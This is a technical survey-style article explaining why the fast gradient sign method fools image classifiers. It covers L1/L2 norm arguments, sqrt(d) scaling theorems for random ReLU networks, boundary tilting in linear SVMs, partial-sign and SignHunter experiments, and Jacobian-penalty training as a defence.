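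The problem is easy because the loss is a single number. Finding the perturbation within a max-norm limit that moves the whole list of logits farthest in Euclidean distance is NP-hard, as Roth and colleagues note, so no efficient general method is known. The largest possible change in any one logit is still simple to compute, as ε times the L1 norm of that logit's row of the Jacobian. In the example, this gives 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18 for the three classes. FGSM reaches the limit for class 1 but not for classes 2 and 3. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise observe that in softmax regression, usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class.

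### Comparison with random noise

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down by ε. This perturbation has the same max norm and L2 norm as the FGSM step and differs only in its signs. To first order, its effect on the loss is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be +ε|g_i| or −ε|g_i|.

The mean of this sum is zero. Its typical size follows from the variance. The tosses are independent, so the variances of the terms add up to ε²(g₁² + … + g_d²), and the standard deviation is the square root of that:

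ε · ‖g‖₂

In the four-input example, this is 0.061, compared with 0.119 for FGSM. Of the sixteen possible sign patterns, half lower the loss, and the second-best raises it by 0.079. A random pattern has a one in sixteen chance of matching the FGSM step. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the chance is about one in 10²³⁶.

Simon-Gabriel's group describe this as the distinguishing mark of adversarial noise. The effects of its coordinates "add up, instead of statistically canceling each other out" as those of random noise do. Goodfellow and colleagues use the zero mean to explain why training on noisy images is an inefficient defence, since the noise often has essentially no effect and in many cases makes the image easier to classify. (The mean is exactly zero only in the first-order approximation. Curvature in the loss adds an average effect of order ε².)

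The advantage of FGSM over typical random noise is therefore the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which always satisfies

1 ≤ ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ ≤ √d

The ratio is 1 if a single input has all the influence, and a randomly chosen sign for that input is then right half the time. The ratio reaches its maximum, √d, if every gradient entry has the same absolute value. In the example it is 1.95, close to the maximum of 2. The maximum is √784, or 28, for MNIST and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values. Real gradients fall short of the maximum because their entries vary in size. If the entries followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio would be about 0.8 times √d, or 22 for MNIST and 310 for the photograph. Hoffman and colleagues apply the same kind of inequality to the whole Jacobian to argue that penalising the squares of its entries also reduces the sum of their absolute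 values.

Finlay and colleagues provide a partial check on trained networks by reporting the largest L1 norm and the largest L2 norm of the loss gradient over the CIFAR-10 test images. These images have 3,072 input values, so the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm can be at most about 55. For ResNet34, a 34-layer network trained without any defence, the largest L1 norm was 2,702 and the largest L2 norm was 73.7. The image with the largest L1 norm can't have an L2 norm above 73.7, so its ratio must be at least 36.6. For their two other undefended networks, the corresponding lower limits are 35 and 32. The ratio for a typical image can't be calculated from these maxima, because the largest L1 and L2 norms may come from different images. On the images with the largest L1 norms, influence was spread over many inputs, and the first-order effect of FGSM was more than thirty times that of typical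 random noise.

The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. Each wrong sign subtracts 2ε|g_i| from the full rise. If all 784 gradient entries of an MNIST digit were equally large and the attacker matched only 60% of the signs, the loss would still rise by 20% of the maximum. That is 5.6 times the typical effect of random signs, which would do as well only about once in a hundred million attempts. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, in general, a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient (g₁r₁ + … + g_d r_d > 0) and a large enough ε. They conclude that adversarial examples fill broad regions, not the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

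### The dot-product argument of 2014 and logistic regression

Goodfellow and colleagues first presented the adding-up argument for a single linear unit, whose Jacobian is its list of weights w. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, giving the dot product w·x. A perturbation r changes the output by w·r. With r = ε · sign(w), the output grows by εmd, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and d is the number of inputs. Since md is the L1 norm of w, this is the formula ε · ‖g‖₁ again, with the weights in place of the loss gradient.

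The output of a linear unit with 784 weights of average size 0.05 would shift by 3.9 under an ε of 0.1, although the average pixel contributes only 0.005. If that output were the logit of a two-class classifier, a shift of 3.9 in the wrong direction would cut a probability of 0.95 to 0.27. Goodfellow's group compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding one message inside another), because the unit responds to the faint pattern that matches its weights even when the image contains much stronger patterns. Goodfellow's group inferred that the effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later lowered that estimate because typical weights shrink as inputs are added.

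For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, the first-order approximation becomes unnecessary. With the labels y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is

L = ln(1 + exp(−s)), where s = y(w·x + b)

The number b is a constant offset, and s is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) derives the loss gradient as w multiplied by a factor, the predicted probability of class +1 minus the target. The target is 1 for class +1 and 0 for class −1, so the factor is always negative for images of class +1 and positive for images of class −1, however confident the classifier is. The gradient's entries therefore have the same signs as those of w for every image of class −1, and the opposite signs for every image of class +1.

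FGSM is then exactly optimal for any ε. The loss depends on the image only through s, and it always rises as s falls. Finding the highest loss within the budget means finding the lowest s, and s is a linear function of the input, so the coordinate-by-coordinate proof applies without a Taylor expansion. The attack lowers the margin by exactly ε · ‖w‖₁, and the loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(ε · ‖w‖₁ − s))

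The corresponding formula in the 2014 paper multiplies ε · ‖w‖₁ by y. That is correct for class +1, but for class −1 it would make the attack lower the loss. The classifier misclassifies an altered image if the original margin s was below ε · ‖w‖₁, and s/‖w‖₁ is the largest max-norm change that a correctly classified image can withstand.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case by training a logistic regression model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered MNIST digits and 99% of them after FGSM with an ε of 0.25. Nearly every digit therefore had a margin of less than a quarter of ‖w‖₁. Before any clipping, the attack used only two perturbations, one for every 3 and its negative for every 7. Plotted as an image, the signs of w look like noise, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect them with the difference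 between a 3 and a 7. The model was small and fitted the data well, so neither overfitting nor the nonlinearity of deep networks can explain this failure.

With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation, even if all the logits are linear. The class weights in g depend on the probabilities, which change as the image moves, so a sign that is right at the starting point can be wrong for a larger step. For example, a classifier with one input might assign probabilities of 0.75 to the true class, 0.20 to class A and 0.05 to class B. Raising the input does not change the true class's logit, but it raises A's logit by 10 per unit and lowers B's by 30. The gradient is 0.20 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.5, so FGSM raises the input. With an ε of 0.1, the true class still has a probability of 0.58, and the attack fails. Lowering the input by 0.1 would have succeeded,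 because it would have given class B a probability of 0.55.

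## How the effect grows with the number of inputs

The attack changes the output of a linear unit by εmd, where m is the average absolute weight and d is the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this formula that a linear model will have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. If the effect does grow in proportion to d, the same ε moves the output 192 times as far for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as for an MNIST digit.

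That holds only if the average weight stays the same when inputs are added, and in neural networks it usually doesn't.

### One neuron with many inputs

Before training, software fills a network with random weights, and their scale has to depend on the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has d inputs of typical size 1 and independent random weights with mean zero and variance v. Its output is a sum of d terms with random signs, so the variance of the output is d·v. If d·v is above 1, signals grow from layer to layer, and if it is below 1, they fade. To prevent this, v is usually set to 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d.

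Simon-Gabriel and colleagues put this weight into the 2014 formula. To keep the argument simple, they treat the neuron's output as if it were the loss. A sign step then has an effect of about

ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

With weights drawn from a bell curve, the average absolute weight is about 0.8/√d. For 784 inputs that is 0.028, and an ε of 0.1 moves the output by 2.2. For the photograph's 150,528 inputs, the average is only 0.002, but the same ε moves the output by 31. If the effect grew in proportion to d, it would be about 430. On an unaltered image, the output typically has size 1 in both cases. The effect would stop growing only if the average size of the gradient's entries shrank like 1/d, but standard initialisation makes it shrink like 1/√d.

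The same growth appears under other norms if the budget allows the same change per pixel at every image size. Changing each of d pixels by ε gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε√d, so Simon-Gabriel's group increased the L2 budget in proportion to √d. This also keeps the ratio of image strength to perturbation strength constant. In this model, the L2 norm of the gradient doesn't depend on d, so the √d growth under an L2 limit comes entirely from the increasing budget and would not occur with a fixed one.

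### The theorem for deep ReLU networks

Simon-Gabriel's group extend the result from one neuron to deep networks under five assumptions:

- A ReLU follows every neuron after the input, and half of the ReLUs are off, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. (This is He initialisation, a standard scheme in which the 2 makes up for the ReLUs that are off.)
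- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Any two weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

For a fully connected network that meets these conditions, every entry of the input-output Jacobian has a typical size of 1/√d. The L1 norm of the loss gradient therefore grows like √d, and so does the first-order effect of FGSM. The result also covers convolutional networks if every input value reaches the output through the same pattern of connections. This condition holds except near the edges of the image. The growth rate doesn't depend on the network's depth or width.

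It may seem odd that the architecture makes no difference, but the proof is short. A Jacobian entry is a sum over all the paths that lead from one pixel to one logit through active ReLUs, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Take a network with d inputs and two hidden layers of widths h₁ and h₂. There are h₁h₂ paths from a given pixel to a given logit. The products have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares. Each layer of weights contributes a factor of 2 divided by its number of inputs, times one half for the ReLUs that are off, so a path contributes 1/(d·h₁·h₂). (The count treats the output like any other neuron, as the proof does.) Multiplying by the number of paths gives

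h₁h₂ · 1/(d·h₁·h₂) = 1/d

The hidden widths cancel, leaving only the number of inputs, d. Summing over classes doesn't change the dependence on d. The rows of the Jacobian are uncorrelated under these assumptions, so the variance of each entry of g is the sum of the squared class weights divided by d.

Trained weights are not independent, so the theorem strictly applies only to untrained networks. It also excludes networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Many modern image classifiers use these connections.

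Average-pooling layers are another exception and provide a test of the theory. Such a layer replaces a block of k values with their mean, so it has fixed weights of 1/k instead of random weights of about 1/√k. These smaller weights should shrink the gradient. If average pooling alone reduced the image to a single value per channel, the effect should not grow with d. Simon-Gabriel's group trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with average pooling, 20 with max pooling and 20 with strided layers, which shrink the image by skipping positions. All had nearly the same accuracy. The networks with average pooling were the most robust, as predicted, but less robust than the theory implied. Their gradients were about ten times larger after training than at initialisation, so training had undone part of the benefit.

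### Tests on trained networks

To find out whether the growth survives training, Simon-Gabriel's group needed images that differed only in size. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, which raised d from 3,072 to as much as 196,608. For each size and each strength of adversarial training, they trained one network with eight convolutional layers. All the networks had the same number of parameters. The filters for larger images had wider gaps between their sampling points so that they covered the same part of the picture. The group took measurements on held-out images over the last 20 rounds of training.

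The copied pixels add no information. A classifier that first averaged each block of copies would be exactly as vulnerable at 256 pixels as at 32, because the average of several changes of at most ε is also at most ε. Any increase in a network's vulnerability with image size in this experiment therefore comes from the network.

Larger images made the networks more vulnerable. After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient grew linearly with √d, and the share of images whose label an attack could change rose with it. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. The attack was PGD with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one 8-bit step. A first-order approximation is most likely to be accurate for such small perturbations. Even so, at 256 pixels per side, vulnerability rose a little less steeply with the gradient norm than at the smaller sizes.

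Training on PGD examples weakened the growth in vulnerability with image size, and a large enough perturbation budget in training removed it. Accuracy hardly fell until the budget reached about 0.0005 on normalised pixels, roughly the point at which the dependence on image size disappeared. The trained networks had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at all four image sizes, as if they had learned to shrink the images back to 32 pixels.

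In a second experiment, the team started from about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, grouped into 12 classes, and shrank them instead. Vulnerability again grew with image size. But this time PGD training gave a better compromise at full resolution than on the shrunken copies, so the extra detail in a real photograph can help a robust classifier.

After about 50 rounds of training, the gradient norms on the training images fell steadily and no longer depended on d, even without adversarial training. On the test images, however, they rose and still scaled like √d. Simon-Gabriel's group suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradient properties of their random starting weights. If so, the theorem about initial weights is relevant to trained networks because training corrects the gradients only near the training images.

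### Tanay and Griffin's objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already rejected the 2014 argument for a different reason. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the change w·r in a linear unit's output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but so does the original output w·x. Whether the label changes depends on the ratio of the two, which stays constant.

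Tanay and Griffin tested this on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, using a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. One model used digits at 28 by 28 pixels and another used the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation, with a little noise added to both sets. Each model misclassified 2.7% of the unaltered digits. With the L2 version of the attack, making the models misclassify 99% of the digits required a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both lengths are about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack gained almost nothing from a 51-fold increase in the number of inputs.

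When the weights are random and unrelated to the image, the perturbation's effect grows faster with d than the ordinary output does. The terms of w·x have mixed signs and largely cancel, so w·x grows only like m√d. Under FGSM, the terms of w·r all have the same sign, so w·r grows like md. For inputs of size 1, the ratio of the perturbation's effect to the ordinary output is therefore about ε√d, whatever the scale of the weights.

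Trained weights, however, are fitted to the images, so the ordinary output can also grow with the number of inputs. In the SVM, neighbouring pixels of an enlarged digit receive similar weights, and the evidence for a 3 accumulates over all of them just as the perturbation does. The convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues were tested in nearly the same way, on enlarged images with no new content, but became more vulnerable. This difference may be partly due to how the models learn. The weights of a linear SVM are a weighted sum of training images, so exact copies of a pixel get equal weights and the model averages the copies. When a fully connected layer is trained from random weights, plain gradient descent changes the weights of all the copies equally, so the random differences between them remain. Strong regularisation, meaning any pressure during training towards simpler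 or smoother solutions, should remove those differences, and adversarial training did remove the growth in vulnerability in the convolutional networks.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. Its images measure 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right about equally. The effect of a sign step adds up fully over the 5,000 pixels on the right, but so does the difference between the classes. The attacker needs an ε of 0.5 to reach the boundary, which turns the right half grey, so a person would also see an image halfway between the classes. Linearity and many inputs are therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

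Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can sort better than chance. An SVM with regularisation kept nearly the same weights and stayed hard to attack. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every noise image in the training set, its weight vector turned by about 87 degrees, and barely visible perturbations changed its answers.

The proposed mechanism is called boundary tilting. Images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and in many directions they hardly vary. A classifier can tilt its boundary far along such a direction without changing how it labels ordinary images, but the tilted boundary then passes close to them. In one calculation with normally distributed data, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance along the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle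 then changes only 0.2% of the labels. For an SVM trained to separate 3s from 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the average 3 and the average 7 from 5% to 92% of a right angle. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

The experiments with SVMs support this mechanism well. For deep networks, Tanay and Griffin offer it only as a hypothesis, based on the perturbations looking like noise in both cases, and they admit that nobody knew how to regularise a deep network suitably. Their objection is about why the weights point in directions that put the boundary so close to the images, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the sign step.

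### Theorems on random networks

The √d theorem describes the size of the gradient, and a large gradient doesn't guarantee that the label changes. Several later theorems establish a change of label for networks with random weights and a single output f(x) whose sign is the predicted class. They share a simple calculation. If the input is scaled so that its entries have a typical size of 1 and its L2 norm is √d, then in a suitably initialised network the output and the L2 norm of its gradient are both around 1. Moving a constant distance along the gradient is then enough to change the sign of the output, as long as the gradient doesn't shrink on the way. That distance is about 1/√d of the input's L2 norm. A step of length 1 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph changes each by less than 0.003.

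Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for ReLU networks in which every layer is far narrower than the one before. Their attack is gradient flow, the limit of taking many tiny steps and recomputing the gradient after each. They showed that the gradient's length stays above a minimum throughout a small region around the input. Its direction may change, so the proof doesn't require the network to be nearly linear, but it also doesn't cover a one-step attack. In a small experiment, they trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits. For most of 1,000 images, each scaled to a length of 28, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original.

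Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to reverse the sign of the output f in random networks with two layers of weights. Their theorem covers smooth activation functions (the functions that a network applies to each neuron's sum) at any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in the input dimension d. It also covers ReLUs if the hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. For smooth activations, the curvature of f is at most about 1/√d, so the gradient hardly changes over any distance much shorter than √d. A ReLU has no curvature in this sense, so the proof instead bounds how many units switch on or off. In the experiments, a gradient step reversed the sign for all the sampled inputs once the input dimension and the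 width both exceeded about 50. Random networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although deeper ones needed more inputs and wider layers.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth whose layers aren't too unequal in width. They also found that if the depth grows fast enough with d, a random network computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), Montanari and Wu studied two-layer networks with a broader class of activation functions.

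| Theorem | Random network | Attack | L2 length of the step, relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow | About 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth or ReLU | One gradient step | About 1/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | One gradient step | At most a constant times 1/√d |
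| *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* | Two layers, general activations | One step | Tends to zero as d grows |

Bubeck and colleagues regard their four theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 linearity hypothesis. But none of the theorems concerns FGSM itself, because they use steps that keep the relative sizes of the gradient entries and measure the length of those steps in the L2 norm.

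The one-step results of 2021 extend easily to sign steps. The proofs show that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction around the input, so the first-order estimate also holds for a sign step. The entries of a random network's gradient look like draws from a bell curve, so the gradient's L1 norm is about 0.8√d times its L2 norm. A sign step therefore need only be about 25% longer than a gradient step to have the same effect, and the ε it requires still shrinks like 1/√d.

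Extending the argument from random weights to trained ones is harder. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether a network that starts out nearly linear stays nearly linear during training.

### Is the classifier at fault, or the data?

All these results trace the vulnerability to the classifier, but other theorems trace it to the geometry of the data, which makes every classifier for the task vulnerable. Daniely and Schacham describe work by Fawzi and colleagues on points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube. However one divides such a shape into a few sizeable classes, most points lie close to a point of another class. Shafahi and colleagues extended this to data produced by certain generative models, and Gilmer and colleagues studied two classes on concentric spheres.

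In some tasks, no classifier can be both accurate and robust to small shifts in every pixel. Suppose every pixel of a grey image is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the classes are "brighter than average" and "darker than average". The mean brightness of a 784-pixel image typically differs from 0.5 by only 0.01, so shifting every pixel by slightly more than that in the opposite direction usually changes the class. With 150,528 pixels, the typical difference is 0.0007. The required ε shrinks like 1/√d here too, but the shift changes the true label, so an accurate classifier has to change its prediction as well.

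Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs are very different from this. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the correlation grows with resolution, so images fill a smaller and smaller part of the available space. A photograph of a beach at noon is much brighter than one of a street at night, however many pixels the camera has. Higher resolution should make classification easier, which is consistent with the better compromise that PGD training reached on full-size ImageNet photographs. Daniely and Schacham add that people recognise such images without being fooled, so a robust classifier evidently exists.

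*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, in some settings, gradient flow on the weights trains a two-layer ReLU network that small L2 perturbations can fool, even though robust networks exist that classify the whole training set correctly. The same perturbation works on every example in the dataset.

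## Experiments that alter the signs or shrink the Jacobian

Most of the theorems on the classifier describe untrained networks. Two kinds of experiment use trained networks to test whether the attack works because many small sensitivities add up. Researchers can alter some of the attack's signs and measure how much damage it still does, or they can train a network to have a smaller Jacobian and see whether the attack gets weaker.

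### Setting only some of the signs correctly

Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry devised the partial-sign test in *Prior Convictions* (2018) to find out how accurate a gradient estimate must be for an attack to work. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on ImageNet and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used conventionally trained networks and sampled 1,000 images from each dataset. They gave a chosen share of the input values the sign that FGSM would use and gave the rest +1 or −1 at random. Every value still moved by the full ε, which was 0.3 for MNIST, 12/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 (about 13/255) for ImageNet. The error rates cover only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, which were 987 for MNIST, 962 for CIFAR-10 and 792 for ImageNet.

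Each of the three networks misclassified about 70% of the images when the perturbation had the correct signs for the 30% of input values with the largest gradient entries.

About 65% of all the signs still matched the gradient and 35% opposed it, because choosing the remaining 70% at random gets about half of them right. The result therefore doesn't show that most of the signs hardly matter.

The adding-up account predicts how much of the attack should survive. Suppose a share q of the input values, picked at random, has the correct sign. Each of these contributes ε|g_i| to the loss, and the randomly signed ones contribute zero on average. The expected first-order rise is then

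q · ε · ‖g‖₁

so random selection at 30% should have the same effect as full FGSM with 30% of the budget. With many inputs, chance hardly disturbs this. If all the gradient entries were equally large, the rise for an MNIST digit would typically differ from its expected value by 10%, and for an ImageNet photograph with 268,203 values by 0.5%.

Selecting the largest entries by absolute value captures a disproportionate share of the L1 norm. If the entries follow a normal distribution centred on zero, those more than t standard deviations from zero hold a share of exp(−t²/2). The largest 30% start at t = 1.04, so they hold 58% of the norm.

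| Signs set correctly | All signs that match | Expected rise, random selection | Expected rise, largest entries first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 10% of full FGSM | 26% |
| 30% | 65% | 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, the top 30% at an ε of 0.3 should then do about as much damage as full FGSM at 0.175, and a random 30% about as much as full FGSM at 0.09. Inkawhich's MNIST network still classified 87.4% of the digits correctly at an ε of 0.1, so a random 30% should fool only about one image in ten on a similar network. The two selections should differ much less on ImageNet, where Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked Inception v3, since that network's accuracy barely changed between 2 and 32 steps when Kurakin and colleagues tested it.

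The figure of 70% can't by itself show that the influence is spread over many inputs, because if only a handful of pixels mattered, they would all be among the top 30% and the attack would lose nothing. Random selection is a better test. If a single pixel held all the influence, it would get the right sign 65% of the time, so the attack would work at full strength on 65% of the images and have the opposite effect on the rest, whereas if the influence were spread evenly, every image would receive nearly the same weakened attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly plot both kinds of selection but state a figure only for the largest entries. They also don't compare either curve with FGSM at a reduced ε, which would test the proportionality directly.

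Histograms of the gradient entries for 1,000 images per dataset provide separate evidence that the influence is spread out, because the magnitudes within an image are mostly similar. In one MNIST digit, for example, they all lie between 0 and 0.002. There are exceptions, and near one image the magnitudes range up to about 0.055.

A second version of the test limits the L2 norm to 3 for MNIST, 127 for CIFAR-10 (on the scale from 0 to 255) and 5 for ImageNet. Because a sign step changes every value by the same amount, this is equivalent to repeating the experiment with ε reduced to 0.107 for MNIST and, on the 0 to 255 scale, to 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for ImageNet. The error rates fell sharply on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even with every sign correct, the attack failed on 32% of the CIFAR-10 images. The number of correct signs an attacker needs therefore depends on ε, and the 70% figure applies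 to larger values of ε.

### Changing only a few pixels

Some attacks change a few pixels by a large amount, with the one-pixel attack as the extreme case. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) describe the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. At each step, the attack uses the Jacobian to find the pixel whose change would most increase the probability of a chosen wrong class, then changes that pixel. They ran it for 80 steps on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10.

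If many small sensitivities have to add up, it may seem odd that such attacks work at all. The explanation is that they have a different budget. Moving 80 MNIST pixels across the whole range from black to white gives a total change of 80, about the same as FGSM with an ε of 0.1, which changes 784 pixels by 0.1 each. The sparse attack can spend that total on the most influential pixels. With bell-curve entries, the largest 80 are on average about two and a half times as large as the typical entry, so to first order the sparse attack would raise the loss about two and a half times as much. (In practice it can't choose freely, because a black pixel can only get brighter.)

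The same 80 pixels have much less effect if each may change by only 0.1. They account for about 26% of the L1 norm, so leaving the other 704 unchanged would lose roughly three quarters of the effect. An attack that must keep every change small therefore needs many small contributions, but a few large, visible changes can also make a classifier fail. Single-pixel attacks are harder to explain with the linear account. If the entries were equally large, moving one pixel across the full range would have about one seventy-eighth of the effect of FGSM at 0.1. A successful one-pixel attack would need either a pixel with exceptional influence or a response that is far from linear.

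### Sign or magnitude

FGSM ignores how large each gradient entry is, and Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, argue that this wastes useful information. In an example with two inputs and a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the sign step is (1, 1), which points 33.7 degrees away from the gradient. In general, the cosine of the angle between the two is

‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

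The cosine of the angle between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient equals FGSM's advantage over random noise divided by the largest value that advantage could take. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the cosine is about 0.8 and the angle is about 37 degrees. On the CIFAR-10 image for which Finlay and colleagues measured the largest L1 norm in ResNet34, the angle is at most about 49 degrees. A random direction would be at nearly 90 degrees to the gradient.

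To correct the direction, Cheng and colleagues use the L2 version of the attack, scaled to the same L2 length as the sign step, and then clip each value to the permitted range. For a single step that already uses the whole budget, clipping removes the L2 step's advantage over the sign step. In the four-input example, the L2 step raises the loss by 0.122, compared with 0.119 for the sign step, but only by moving input 1 past the limit of 0.1. Clipping input 1 to that limit reduces the rise to 0.110.

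The method can help when an attack takes many small steps. Early on, no pixel has reached its limit, so influential pixels can change quickly without exceeding it. Sign steps can also overshoot. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a loss whose maximum is inside the permitted region, where steps of a fixed size in each coordinate jump back and forth around it. If the loss were linear, the maximum would be at a corner of the region, and sign steps would go straight there. The argument against the sign therefore depends on curvature and on taking several steps.

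The gains Cheng and colleagues report are for black-box transfer, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. For untargeted attacks, they report an improvement of up to 27.5%, with an average of 9.5% in the abstract and 11.3% in the introduction. These results don't test whether the sign step is optimal, because a step that transfers better doesn't necessarily raise the loss more on the network that produced it. The new method also still relies on the combined effect of small changes to many pixels.

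Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly take the opposite view and discard magnitudes. Their black-box attack, SignHunter, can query the model's loss but not its gradient. It starts with an arbitrary list of signs and flips all of them, then each half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip whenever the loss doesn't fall. They compared it with three attacks that estimate the whole gradient from queries. The table shows how often each attack failed on 1,000 images with at most 10,000 queries per image.

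| Dataset | Max-norm limit: SignHunter | Max-norm limit: best rival | L2 limit: SignHunter | L2 limit: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 63% | 4% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7% | 37% | 21% | 39% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 7% | 23% | 11% |

SignHunter had the lower failure rate in every comparison except ImageNet under an L2 limit. It did relatively worse in the L2 tests, as expected for a search for signs alone, because the best first-order step under an L2 limit also depends on the sizes of the gradient entries. The size of SignHunter's lead is less certain. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the rival attacks themselves, on an artificial loss function, and one of those attacks failed on 95% of the CIFAR-10 images under the max-norm limit but on only 39% under the L2 limit.

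SignHunter fooled the MNIST network on every image, after an average of about 12 queries. By the twelfth query it has flipped no block smaller than an eighth of the image, or 98 pixels, so it can't have found most of the 784 signs individually. If it started from random signs and the gradient entries were equally large and unrelated, choosing the better orientation for eight blocks would match only about 54% of the signs and produce 8% of the full first-order rise. The attack may succeed because neighbouring pixels need the same sign, or because shifting whole strips of the image by 0.3 does a different kind of damage. The pseudocode suggests all +1 as a possible start, which would brighten or darken entire strips. Either way, the result shows that harmful directions are common at this budget, but it is weak evidence about the sum of individually chosen signs.

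On CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit, SignHunter also failed less often than FGSM (on 21% of the images, compared with 32%), even though FGSM uses the true gradient. The gradient describes how the loss changes only very close to the image, while SignHunter measures the loss after a change of the full permitted size. Evidently, some of the gradient's signs are wrong for a change that large.

### Penalising the Jacobian during training

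The other kind of experiment leaves the attack alone and alters the network. Hoffman and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) · Σ_{c,i} (J_{c,i})²

The sum of the Jacobian's squared entries is the square of its Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is the L2 norm of the table's entries read as one long list. The constant λ, 0.01 in most of the experiments, sets the strength of the penalty, and the software averages the sum over each batch of training images.

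Hoffman and colleagues use random projections to avoid a separate backward pass for each class. For each image, the software draws a random list v of C numbers with an L2 norm of 1, forms the weighted sum of the logits v₁z₁ + … + v_C z_C, and computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the input. On average, C times the squared length of that gradient equals the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, because the cross terms between classes cancel over many draws. For the cat photograph, the squared entries in the cat, dog and ship rows sum to 5.25, 4.5 and 2.25, for a total of 12. If v picked out one logit at a time, the three estimates would be 15.75, 13.5 and 6.75, which average 12.

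The variance formula that Hoffman and colleagues derive implies that a single estimate has a typical error of up to about 120% with ten classes. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces this to about 12%. In their MNIST test, one projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for the small MNIST network, and about twice as long for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10.

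The next table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images and the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian for two convolutional networks. Weight decay is a penalty on the squared weights, and dropout switches off random units during training.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
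| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

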